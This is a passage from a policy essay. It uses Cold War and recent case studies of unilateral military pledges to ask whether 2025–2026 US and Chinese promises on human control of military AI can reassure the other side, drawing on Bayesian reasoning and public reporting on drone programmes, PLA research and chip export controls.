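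The United States might begin by announcing that, for a year, one drone unit in the Pacific would train only with a live radio link to its operators, and by letting Chinese listening stations pick up the signals. But those signals would also help China jam the link in a war. Moving the unit's long-range launchers back to Hawaii would be a larger concession but safer to show, because Chinese satellites could count the launchers without learning anything about their software.

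## How governments read earlier pledges of restraint

Mikhail Gorbachev came close to following Osgood's advice in December 1988, when he announced large cuts in Soviet forces without making them conditional on anything NATO did. Other governments have made less demanding unilateral promises. Historians can now read some of what officials wrote in secret about the Cold War cases, but for the recent ones they have to rely on votes, official reports and what each side did next.

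| Pledge | What it cost | Could a rival check it? | How rivals responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1982: no first use of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | No | NATO did not rely on it |
| China, since 1964: no first use of nuclear weapons | Little, apart from keeping its forces slow to launch | Partly, from how it stored warheads | American experts still disagree |
| Soviet Union, 1988: unilateral cuts in troops and tanks | Much of its ability to attack by surprise | Yes, once units began to leave | Doubt, then a new assessment in late 1989 |
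| China, 2015: "no intention to militarize" the Spratly Islands | Almost nothing | Yes, from the air | Surprise, then an accusation of bad faith |
| United States, 2022: no destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles | Little | Yes | China and Russia voted against the idea |

### Promising not to use nuclear weapons first

In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised in a message to the United Nations that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. He did not have to move a missile or disband a unit to keep his word. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more tanks in Europe than NATO, and NATO's plans allowed it to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. The same promise would therefore have constrained NATO far more, and NATO declined to make it.

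The Soviet Union had at least as much reason to promise not to use nuclear weapons first if it intended to invade western Europe as if it did not. An invader with more tanks would want the war to stay non-nuclear, and might hope that West German voters would press NATO to give up first use too. NATO governments could therefore learn very little about Soviet aims from the pledge.

After German reunification, the German defence ministry studied some 25,000 East German documents on the Warsaw Pact's war planning, and the Wilson Center published its report in English. The National Security Archive (2005) summarised a later collection of papers from across the alliance. The collection includes plans from the 1960s onwards to attack deep into western Europe, and plans to use nuclear weapons first, "ostensibly to preempt" a Western first strike. The Pact continued to rehearse an offensive, with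 simulated nuclear strikes, until 1990.

These papers do not quite prove that Brezhnev was lying. Armies plan for wars that their leaders never mean to start, and some of the plans are older than the pledge. Soviet generals may also have seen a pre-emptive strike as a response to an attack that NATO had in effect begun. In a Cold War assessment made available by the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or to avoid general defeat, and that Pact strategists took only pre-emption seriously.

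If the analysts were right, the Soviet Union had promised not to start a nuclear war it hardly wanted, but still planned to fire first in the most likely case, when it believed the enemy was about to fire. A general in that position has the strongest motive to fire first, and his belief may be mistaken. NATO was sensible not to rely on the promise. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were much weaker.

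Better information would not necessarily have helped either side. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* (2003), spies for East Germany obtained NATO's actual war plans, which were essentially defensive. This gave East German and Soviet leaders better access to NATO's intentions than any inspector could have, but they interpreted the plans to fit what they already believed and took them as cover for a coming first strike. Their fear peaked in 1983.

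On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has repeated the promise ever since. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's commitment to no first use "at any time". Like the Soviet pledge, this one required little sacrifice. For decades China had so few missiles that firing first at either superpower would have been close to suicide, whatever its leaders wanted.

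But China also kept its forces in a state consistent with its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Its mobile missile units have stored their warheads centrally, apart from the missiles. This is a real sacrifice, because a surprise attack might destroy the warheads before crews could collect them. Mount (2024) describes such practices as designed in part to make the policy more credible. They also gave a rival something to watch for, since trucks would have to carry the warheads to the launchers before China could strike first.

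Newer Chinese weapons need less preparation before launch. The United States expects China to keep many missiles in silos and submarines ready to launch on warning, meaning as soon as sensors detect an incoming attack. Launching on warning of a real attack would not break China's no-first-use pledge, because the enemy would have fired first. However, a missile that crews can launch within minutes in retaliation can be launched just as quickly in a first strike. The pledge's wording has not changed since 1964, but the preparation time, which used to reassure Washington a little, is now much shorter.

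The Pentagon estimated in a December 2025 report that China had loaded about 100 missiles into new silos near Mongolia, according to WHMI's *China quietly loads 100 ICBMs new missile silos near Mongolia*. The report also estimated that China's warhead stockpile stayed in the low 600s in 2024 because production had slowed. The Pentagon believes China wants low-yield warheads, partly to deter non-nuclear attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Using such a warhead in response to a conventional attack would break China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

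The Nation (Thailand)'s *China's expanding nuclear arsenal* reports that the Pentagon has judged that Chinese strategy probably allows first use of nuclear weapons if conventional strikes threaten the survival of the nuclear force. China's defence ministry replied that its strategy is one of self-defence. The disagreement is partly about an ambiguous event. An American missile aimed at a Chinese conventional launcher might destroy a nuclear one nearby, and officers in Beijing might then feel that the United States had started a nuclear war without using a nuclear weapon.

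American doubts about China's no-first-use policy predate the missile silos in its current nuclear build-up. *Chinese Military Power*, from the Federation of American Scientists, discusses an earlier Pentagon report that gave more space than its predecessors to whether China would abandon the policy. China's arsenal was then a small fraction of the American one. Experts now disagree about what the build-up means. Some see a response to American missile defences and precision weapons, while others see a more aggressive strategy that relies more on first use. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers both views incomplete.

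In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) takes a harder line, arguing that the Pentagon has a poor record of predicting how fast China's arsenal would grow. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". These underestimates are a good reason to expect more warheads, but they do not show what China would do with them, since a benign state that feared losing its small arsenal to a first strike would also build more.

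For 62 years China has kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never been losing a major war in which using them might have prevented defeat. A hostile China would have kept the pledge in peacetime too, so the record is much better evidence that China is not reckless than that it would hold back in a war over Taiwan.

### Gorbachev's tanks

At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced military cuts that other governments could count. He said that within two years the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people. It would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disband six tank divisions there.

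The tank divisions were the most important part of Gorbachev's pledge. The 500,000 men were about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, and the 50,000 about a tenth of the troops stationed in the three countries. But Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* calculated that he was removing more than 40 per cent of the tank divisions deployed forward in eastern Europe, the units that would have led a surprise attack. Arnold Horelick, who directed a centre for Soviet studies, said they mattered more to him than the half-million men (Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed*). Losing them would matter less to a Soviet Union that expected only to defend itself than to one that hoped to invade western Europe.

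American officials were cautious about Gorbachev's 1988 offer to cut Soviet troops. The Pentagon wanted to study the offer before deciding whether it changed the military balance, and some military sources worried that it would lull NATO into cutting its own budgets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988). The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits, so it might have had to shrink its army anyway. Nobody in the West knew whether the men going home would come from combat units or construction brigades. Even after the cut, the Soviet Union would have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States.

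These questions were fair, because a hostile government might well disband construction brigades it could no longer fill and call it a gesture of peace. The doubts continued after George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* explains that some of his officials suspected Gorbachev of trying to separate the United States from West Germany and other allies. The National Security Archive (2018) describes the new administration as reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway.

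American analysts then watched what the Soviet army did. In October 1989 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, reviewed the withdrawals in a memorandum that the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media has put online. By then Moscow had raised its planned withdrawal to 5,300 tanks. The council noted that the cuts were "totally unilateral" and that the Soviets could change them at any time. But it also thought Gorbachev had a strong interest in showing that he was keeping his promises.

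American perceptions of the military balance changed only in late 1989, when the Soviet cuts were under way, and not when Gorbachev announced them. This fits the idea that a rival believes a sacrifice when it can see it, but other events that autumn make the effect of the cuts hard to isolate. Communist governments were falling across eastern Europe, and Gorbachev did not send troops to save them, which gave American analysts a better reason than the cuts to fear the Soviet Union less.

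### What leaders notice and what their analysts count

President Ronald Reagan had largely changed his mind about Soviet intentions before Gorbachev announced the cuts. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo traced how this happened in a 2013 article and in her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials. She studied American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

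Theorists usually expect governments to judge a rival by its costly actions, such as leaving a war, or by changes in its armed forces. Yarhi-Milo argues that who is judging matters more. Political leaders give great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of people they have met, and fit it to their own theories about the rival. Intelligence agencies spend much of their effort counting weapons, so they tend to infer intentions from those counts.

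Reagan described Soviet aims as expansionist until the middle of 1987. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider after Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles. Two further steps in 1988 persuaded them. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and an independent judiciary at a Communist Party conference. A Soviet leadership that was only pretending to change would have given up a lot by taking either step.

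But Reagan also relied on gestures that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them received exit permits. The two men met at four summits, and Reagan came to call him a friend. In Yarhi-Milo's account, Reagan explicitly credited these meetings for much of his confidence. In principle, a skilful leader with hostile intentions could have been just as charming.

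The same Soviet concessions did not persuade Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo suggests that he may have dismissed evidence that contradicted his beliefs, or that he had simply spent less time with Soviet leaders. Weinberger also treated Gorbachev's commitment to communism as the best guide to his intentions.

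Intelligence analysts were similarly wary in their estimates from 1985 to 1987. They concluded that Gorbachev wanted better relations so that the United States would challenge Soviet interests less and spend less on defence, while he preserved Soviet military power. They also overestimated Soviet nuclear forces and military spending, which Yarhi-Milo thinks led them to overstate Soviet hostility. At the end of his term, the president was much more trusting than the agencies that briefed him had been.

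Part of this disagreement could be rational. Suppose two officials each think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is benign, and both think that 90 per cent of benign governments would make a certain cut. The first thinks that only 20 per cent of hostile governments would make it. The second puts that figure at 80 per cent because he suspects that the rival's economy is failing. After the cut, the first official should raise his estimate that the rival is benign to 66 per cent under Bayes' rule, and the second to only 33 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions, so they would have to settle their disagreement about the rival's economy to reach the same estimate.

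Yarhi-Milo thinks that some leaders do not revise their beliefs even after a costly signal, and that others revise theirs after gestures that should not count as evidence. Weinberger fits the first description, but he is only one case, and his private papers were still classified when she wrote, so she had to rely mostly on memoirs and interviews. Reagan's case is harder for her critics to dispute because he explained his reasons so often.

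Experiments also find that people read the same signal differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and the Israeli public. Both of Fearon's mechanisms, tied hands and sunk costs, made leaders and the public see a country as more resolved. How credible the leaders found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

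Like Quek's experiment on the four kinds of cost, the study concerns resolve, not peaceful intent, but it weakens the hope that experienced politicians would agree on what a pledge means. *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which strongly resolved players were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but the players on the receiving end did not back down as the senders expected. A government may therefore make what it feels is a painful sacrifice without impressing the other side.

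The division between leaders and analysts is a problem for a promise about AI. Trump and Xi met in person, and an understanding between two presidents is the sort of evidence that persuaded Reagan. But their intelligence agencies will be counting chips, data centres and drones. A pledge that leaves all of these in civilian use gives analysts no reduction to count, whereas the removal of Soviet tanks eventually did. A successor who was not at the meeting will have the agencies' counts without the personal relationship.

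### The Spratly Islands

At the White House with President Barack Obama on 25 September 2015, President Xi Jinping said there was "no intention to militarize" behind China's building work in the Spratly Islands. China had been piling sand and concrete on reefs there, in a part of the South China Sea that several countries claim. The two presidents had talked for two and a half hours over a private dinner the evening before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

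Xi gave up nothing by saying this. Stabroek News' *Xi denies China turning artificial islands into military bases* (2015) reported that satellite pictures already showed one finished runway of military length and work on what looked like two more. In July the commander of American forces in the Pacific had described hangars on Fiery Cross Reef that appeared to be for fighter aircraft. China had also repeatedly said it would use the islands for military defence. Unless Xi meant to reverse that policy, he was using "militarize" more narrowly than most of his audience would.

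Xi was also stating an intention, not promising to refrain from anything, and a government's intentions can change within months. According to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Xi in Washington*, the remark "raised eyebrows". A month later the US Navy sent a destroyer close to one of the artificial islands. It is unclear whether Obama had believed Xi, but his government did not act as though it was reassured.

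The statement was easy to check because hangars are hard to hide on a treeless reef. By August 2016 new photographs had cast doubt on it, as The New York Times reported in *New photos cast doubt on China's vow not to militarize disputed islands*. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise, citing strong evidence that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the islands. It said this violated Xi's promise. Chinese officials maintained that the facilities were defensive and that it was American patrols that were militarizing the area.

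Xi may have been deceiving Obama when he said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, or he may have changed his mind after US naval patrols began and an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in 2016. Anti-aircraft missiles on a reef also protect the people stationed there, so the two governments were partly repeating the old argument about whether a weapon is defensive. Washington could see exactly what China had built but could not use it to prove what Xi had intended in 2015.

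The episode probably made later Chinese statements less informative, even true ones, because American officials now have more reason to think a hostile Chinese government would readily offer reassurance. The word "major" in the Shenzhen understanding could cause the same trouble as "militarize", since each side may define it for itself and then accuse the other of breaking the understanding.

### A test ban that the United States could afford

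In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to hit a satellite. Such tests scatter debris that can destroy other satellites. The 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968 had produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

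The promise was unusually easy to check. The State Department pointed out that many parties could verify it and work out who had broken it. Any country with good radars can see a satellite break into fragments.

One could object that the United States no longer needed anti-satellite tests. It had destroyed a satellite in 1985 and another in 2008, the second with an adapted missile-defence interceptor. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that it had not stated an intention to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon since the Cold War. The United States also depends heavily on satellites, so it had a selfish reason to want less debris. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) said that the declaration made firm a policy that had been implicit since 2008.

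As Carnegie pointed out, the wording still allowed the United States to fire an anti-satellite missile at an imaginary target, so long as it did not hit anything. The United States also kept the interceptors, which are also used for missile defence. A Chinese planner who worried about losing satellites in a war could fully believe the pledge and still expect to lose them. In this respect it is the closest of the five to a promise about AI, because the United States limited one visible use of a capability that it continued to own and improve for other reasons.

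In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported a resolution against destructive anti-satellite missile tests by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, according to SpaceNews (2023). These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed satellites in such tests. Fewer governments promised not to conduct the tests than voted for the resolution, and Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) counted 37 that had done so by October 2023. Most of the 37 had no such weapon, so they gave up as little as the non-nuclear states that endorsed the Political Declaration.

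China and Russia had long promoted a treaty against weapons in space, which the United States had opposed without offering an alternative, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. To Moscow or Beijing, the moratorium could look like an attempt to change the subject from weapons, which the United States refused to limit, to debris, which it wanted to limit. Their votes therefore do not show that they thought the promise was false, since they may have expected the United States to keep it and still not felt reassured.

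A later American government could drop the 2022 pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests without asking Congress. In 2025 Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* urged Washington to keep it, and noted that 54 companies from 17 countries had signed a statement of support. That same year Trump ordered a missile-defence system that would include space-based interceptors (Raju, *Space security governance*, 2026). These would not break the pledge, but a rival would have more to fear from them than from another test.

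### What five cases can support

Rivals changed their assessments most clearly after Gorbachev's cuts, the only one of the five pledges that removed forces an aggressor would badly need. They did so after the units had started to leave, not when he gave the speech. This is roughly what Kydd's model predicts. Being able to check a pledge was evidently not enough to change assessments this clearly, because outsiders could check the American moratorium and Xi's statement about as well as they could count tanks.

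The two no-first-use pledges suggest that a promise's credibility depends more on a country's military forces than on the promise's wording. China's pledge was more convincing than the Soviet Union's while China kept its warheads in storage, but it has become less convincing as China loads missiles into its silos. An army that promised human control over AI and kept its units dependent on that control would be in a similar position to the older Chinese force. Its rival would then have to watch for the units becoming able to operate without human control.

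One success is weak evidence for a general rule. Gorbachev's cuts required sacrifice, were visible, and came alongside other concessions, including the missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and reform at home. None of the other four cases helps to separate the effects of these factors. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because one pledge is remembered for helping to end the Cold War and others for becoming notorious, while a quiet promise that calmed a border dispute would have left fewer documents. The evidence of what governments believed is also uneven. American archives on Gorbachev are largely open, but China's and Russia's views of the 2022 moratorium have to be guessed from speeches and votes.

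The cases also provide little evidence about a capability that stays in civilian hands. The anti-satellite pledge comes nearest, but the interceptors that the United States kept were military. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better comparison, and a discouraging one. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then developed them inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments began to grasp the scale of this work only after one of Biopreparat's senior scientists defected in 1989.

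## What the United States and China did after the pledges

No defector or leaked document has yet shown the United States or China breaking a promise about military AI. But the promises require so little that a hostile government would probably have kept them too. Suppose 99 per cent of benign governments and 95 per cent of hostile ones would go two years without a visible breach. A rival that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the other side was benign should then raise its estimate to only 51 per cent.

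Both governments built drones, bought software and reorganised their forces. None of this broke their pledges, but a rival could still find it alarming.

| Act | Does it break a pledge? | Why a rival might worry |
|---|---|---|
| US Replicator programme, 2023 | No | It aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones, with China in mind |
| US military AI strategy, January 2026 | Not by itself, though skipping tests under it could | It puts speed ahead of caution |
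| American use of AI in the Iran war | Apparently not | American forces have now practised with AI in a real war |
| China's planned "intelligent military system", July 2026 | No | It would build AI into the whole force |
| US Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | No | It would give autonomous weapons their own organisation and doctrine |
| US chip controls, November 2026 | No | They are meant to keep China behind |

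### American programmes under two presidents

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, six months after the State Department presented the Political Declaration. Under Replicator, the Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. This was compatible with the declaration, which doesn't limit how many such systems a state buys. Washington could also call the systems defensive, since their most obvious use would be to stop a Chinese invasion fleet bound for Taiwan. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that description, because it regards Taiwan as part of China.

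Replicator's work continued after Biden left office, under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In July 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) put that group's missions and funding under a single manager through a memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. Only the defence secretary and his deputy outrank this manager on buying unmanned systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The United States had already refused to sign the text at A Coruña. An analyst in Beijing might reasonably expect American drone programmes to outlast American promises about how to use them.

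Hegseth set out the Department of War's wider policy in a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and called military AI a race. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend). One of his seven priority projects, Agent Network, would develop AI for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funding.

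Hegseth also wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon could do this routinely, the conversion time for software would be very short. But ChatGPT took more than six months to reach the Pentagon's platform after OpenAI signed its agreement, so a rival should treat the 30 days as a goal.

The memorandum comes closest to breaking a pledge on testing, which the Political Declaration says should be rigorous. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. If the board waived the tests for a targeting program, the United States would be acting against the declaration. The memorandum makes that possible but is not evidence that it has happened. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force,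 and it has a classified annex that a Chinese reader cannot see.

Hegseth also required contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involves this kind of term. An appeals court has upheld the company's blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Much of the organization that carried out Hegseth's AI policy predated it. DefenseScoop reports that Biden's officials set up the Pentagon's chief AI office in late 2021 and had it report directly to the deputy secretary. Hegseth kept the office but told it to measure how fast projects deploy AI and to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. A Chinese official who had studied the office under Biden would have learned little about the instructions it would receive next, though a fair amount about its staff.

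The change of government also weakened whatever reassurance Biden had achieved. Suppose his pledges had made Beijing 80 per cent sure that his government was benign. Suppose Beijing also thinks a new president has a 60 per cent chance of keeping his predecessor's aims, and is otherwise as likely to be hostile as benign. Beijing should then be 68 per cent sure that the next government is benign before seeing anything it does. American analysts do not have to make this allowance for China, where Xi has been in charge throughout, although he could also change his mind.

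### The Iran war and the new command

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American specialists in military AI, told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had used AI in the war with Iran, notably to support intelligence analysis and planning. This would be consistent with every American pledge if people approved the strikes. China's state security minister called the strikes AI-directed, which suggests the software had a larger role, and there is not enough public evidence to tell who is right.

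*The rise of algorithmic war*, an opinion article in Annahar, traces the technology used in Iran to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. The article draws on a book by Katrina Manson, who interviewed more than 200 people and described a small group pushing the project through the Pentagon's inertia. If the technology took nearly a decade to get from the start of Maven to its use in Iran, that supports the view that armies absorb AI slowly. It also means that the United States has already done much of the slow work of adopting AI, which a promise made today would not undo.

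Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, days after Xi visited Washington. A four-star officer will lead it. The last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services will set up its own component. Hegseth said that autonomous systems had enormous implications for "equipment, doctrine, organization", which is close to a definition of military integration.

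The command will not exist for about a year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. A preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, will bring frontline troops together with entrepreneurs. Elon Musk, the weapons maker Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead a separate study of future warfare. A rival can therefore watch the organisation take shape, which gives it more warning than a change in software would.

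A new command is modest evidence of hostile aims, because a benign state that had studied the war in Ukraine might also want one. Suppose 70 per cent of benign governments and 90 per cent of hostile ones would create it. A rival that had put the chance that the United States is benign at 50 per cent should then lower it to 44 per cent. An analyst in Beijing who treated the January strategy, the July reorganisation and the new command as three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would arrive at 32 per cent. That would be too low, because one defence secretary took all three steps for much the same reason.

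Some members of Congress want firmer limits. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment, and to protect soldiers' skills, as the armed forces adopt AI. Frudd reports that neither has passed. If they passed, Beijing would have a US commitment that is harder to reverse than a remark at a summit.

### What China's army says, studies and buys

On 30 July 2026 Xi chaired a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, on modernising the armed forces. He called for the military to use more "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually create an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). This is probably the July meeting that La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) describes as being about military AI, although AI was only part of the agenda. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Xi wanted central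 ministries and local governments to strongly support building up defence, and the army and civilian authorities to work closely together. An American reader would conclude that the government intends to use its civilian economy for military purposes.

Neither version mentions human control of AI. This does not contradict Chinese diplomats, who promised both human control and more AI in the armed forces at A Coruña. Xi did insist on the Party's absolute leadership over the army, which gives the Party its own reason to keep people in charge of weapons, whether or not its intentions are benign.

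*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how Chinese officers think about AI, published by RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It also covers the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, which ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains. Two officers in an air-defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described software that would assign targets to weapons and complete the kill chain autonomously.

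Fielding such a system for a major attack would go against what Bessent says Xi agreed to in Shenzhen. But an article by two officers is not policy, and the American directive also leaves room for machines to fire by themselves in air defence. Hegseth's Agent Network and the Chinese officers' proposal are more alike than either government's account of the other would suggest.

Much of the Chinese research is far from use in combat. Wang and colleagues found real examples of the PLA using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or to get many autonomous systems to fight together. However, they also cite a Chinese state television report from January 2026 on tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. An army could say that a human was involved in an attack run this way, even though the operator would have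 about 0.3 seconds for each target if every drone found one in the same minute.

Wang and colleagues also judge that, as of late 2025, AI systems still needed human decisions in complex or ambiguous combat. To the extent this is still true, neither army gives up much by promising to keep people involved, because it could not yet fight well without them.

Procurement records give more direct evidence of what the PLA wants to field. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET (2026), analyses more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. None was for a major weapon. Many were for ways to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, or to counter American satellites. Others were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA values partly because it doubts the quality of its officers. The budgets were mostly small and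 the deadlines often three to six months, so the PLA seems to have been experimenting.

The requests for undersea sensors would trouble an American planner most, because part of the US nuclear deterrent is on submarines. But the sensors might also find attack submarines, which the PLA would face in a war over Taiwan. The requests provide almost no evidence about the Lima statement, since they end six weeks after it.

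Many of the requests were aimed at companies that had not worked for the PLA before, and some such companies are eager to help. In a 2025 white paper promoting its services, the Chinese firm Landship said its system, built on Huawei chips, could quickly pick out targets in satellite images. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system using the Chinese commercial model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Taipei Times (2025) reported both claims. Landship's claim is weak evidence because it comes from promotional material, and the speed of the Xi'an system doesn't show that its assessments were good. Still, the PLA evidently has willing suppliers who can start from civilian technology.

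### Chinese fears for the missiles

Chinese researchers have been reading American plans in the same way. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies by civilian and military authors and published his findings on 23 November 2026, four days after the Shenzhen meeting. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his findings. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and the researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and destroy those missiles faster.

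A small improvement in American technology could greatly reduce the number of Chinese mobile launchers that survive an attack. If China had 100 launchers and better software let the United States destroy 98 of them instead of 90, two would survive instead of ten.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". World Journal's *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了* presents this as a hypothetical scenario. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that Beijing fears AI would let the United States quickly hit weapons that come out of hiding or begin to move.

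Suppose a launcher needs 20 minutes outside its tunnel to fire, and an American missile needs 12 minutes to reach it. If the Americans take 15 minutes to decide, their missile arrives after 27 minutes, when the launcher has already fired. If they take 90 seconds, it arrives after 13.5 minutes and destroys the launcher. Such speed would matter mainly once a war had begun, because a government planning a surprise attack could take weeks to decide. A president could personally give the order within 90 seconds, so the United States could act this quickly without breaking the Lima statement.

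It is unclear how much of this is close to happening. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the study records fears and does not show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. The study also contains no official statement from Beijing. Scharre and Depp think that the Pentagon's work on AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. That would do little to reassure Chinese missile officers, because intelligence analysis includes using software to find missile launchers in satellite images.

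Researchers who study threats will also tend to find them, and a review of recent papers cannot show whether the Lima statement made Chinese experts more or less afraid. It does show that many still feared losing China's missiles. The statement does not address that fear, because a promise that a person will order an attack does not protect the missiles from it.

According to La Nouvelle Tribune's summary of the Times report, no official talks followed the 2024 Lima statement. This is hard to reconcile with the South China Morning Post's account of American, Chinese and Russian officials negotiating for weeks before the Shenzhen summit, unless the Times meant talks on carrying out the statement. Either way, two years passed without a public agreement on what human control requires. The Times also suggests that fear for its missiles could make China less willing to limit its arsenal, which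 it has been building up for about a decade so that enough missiles survive.

### Chips and staying ahead

The US government's distrust of China is clearest in its export controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

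These controls break no promise, because neither country has promised to trade in chips. They came too early to be a response to the Shenzhen understanding, but they came two years after the Lima statement, which had not stopped Washington from worrying about Chinese computing power. Probasco and colleagues treat commercial chips as military products, as does an American commission. They warn that looser controls would help the PLA's sensing and command systems, and the commission had said that month that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best chips.

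The controls reveal much less about American aims. Both a benign United States that feared the PLA and a hostile one that planned to keep China weak would want them. But they probably make Beijing more afraid. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told the Times that the American lead in chips adds to China's worry about its missiles. The longer the controls preserve that lead, the more reason Chinese planners have to think that American software will find the launchers first.

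American leaders' statements about the race can only have added to this. On the day Bessent insisted on staying ahead, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. If Beijing agrees, a promise about who approves an operation is unlikely to persuade it to hold back.

### Accidents as the simpler explanation

None of this would count against the pledges if both governments wanted them only to prevent accidents. Bessent described them that way when he said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he would oppose any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. A government with that attitude would agree to an incident channel and a rule about human involvement while continuing to restrict chips and organise for autonomous war, which is roughly what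 Washington did in the autumn of 2026.

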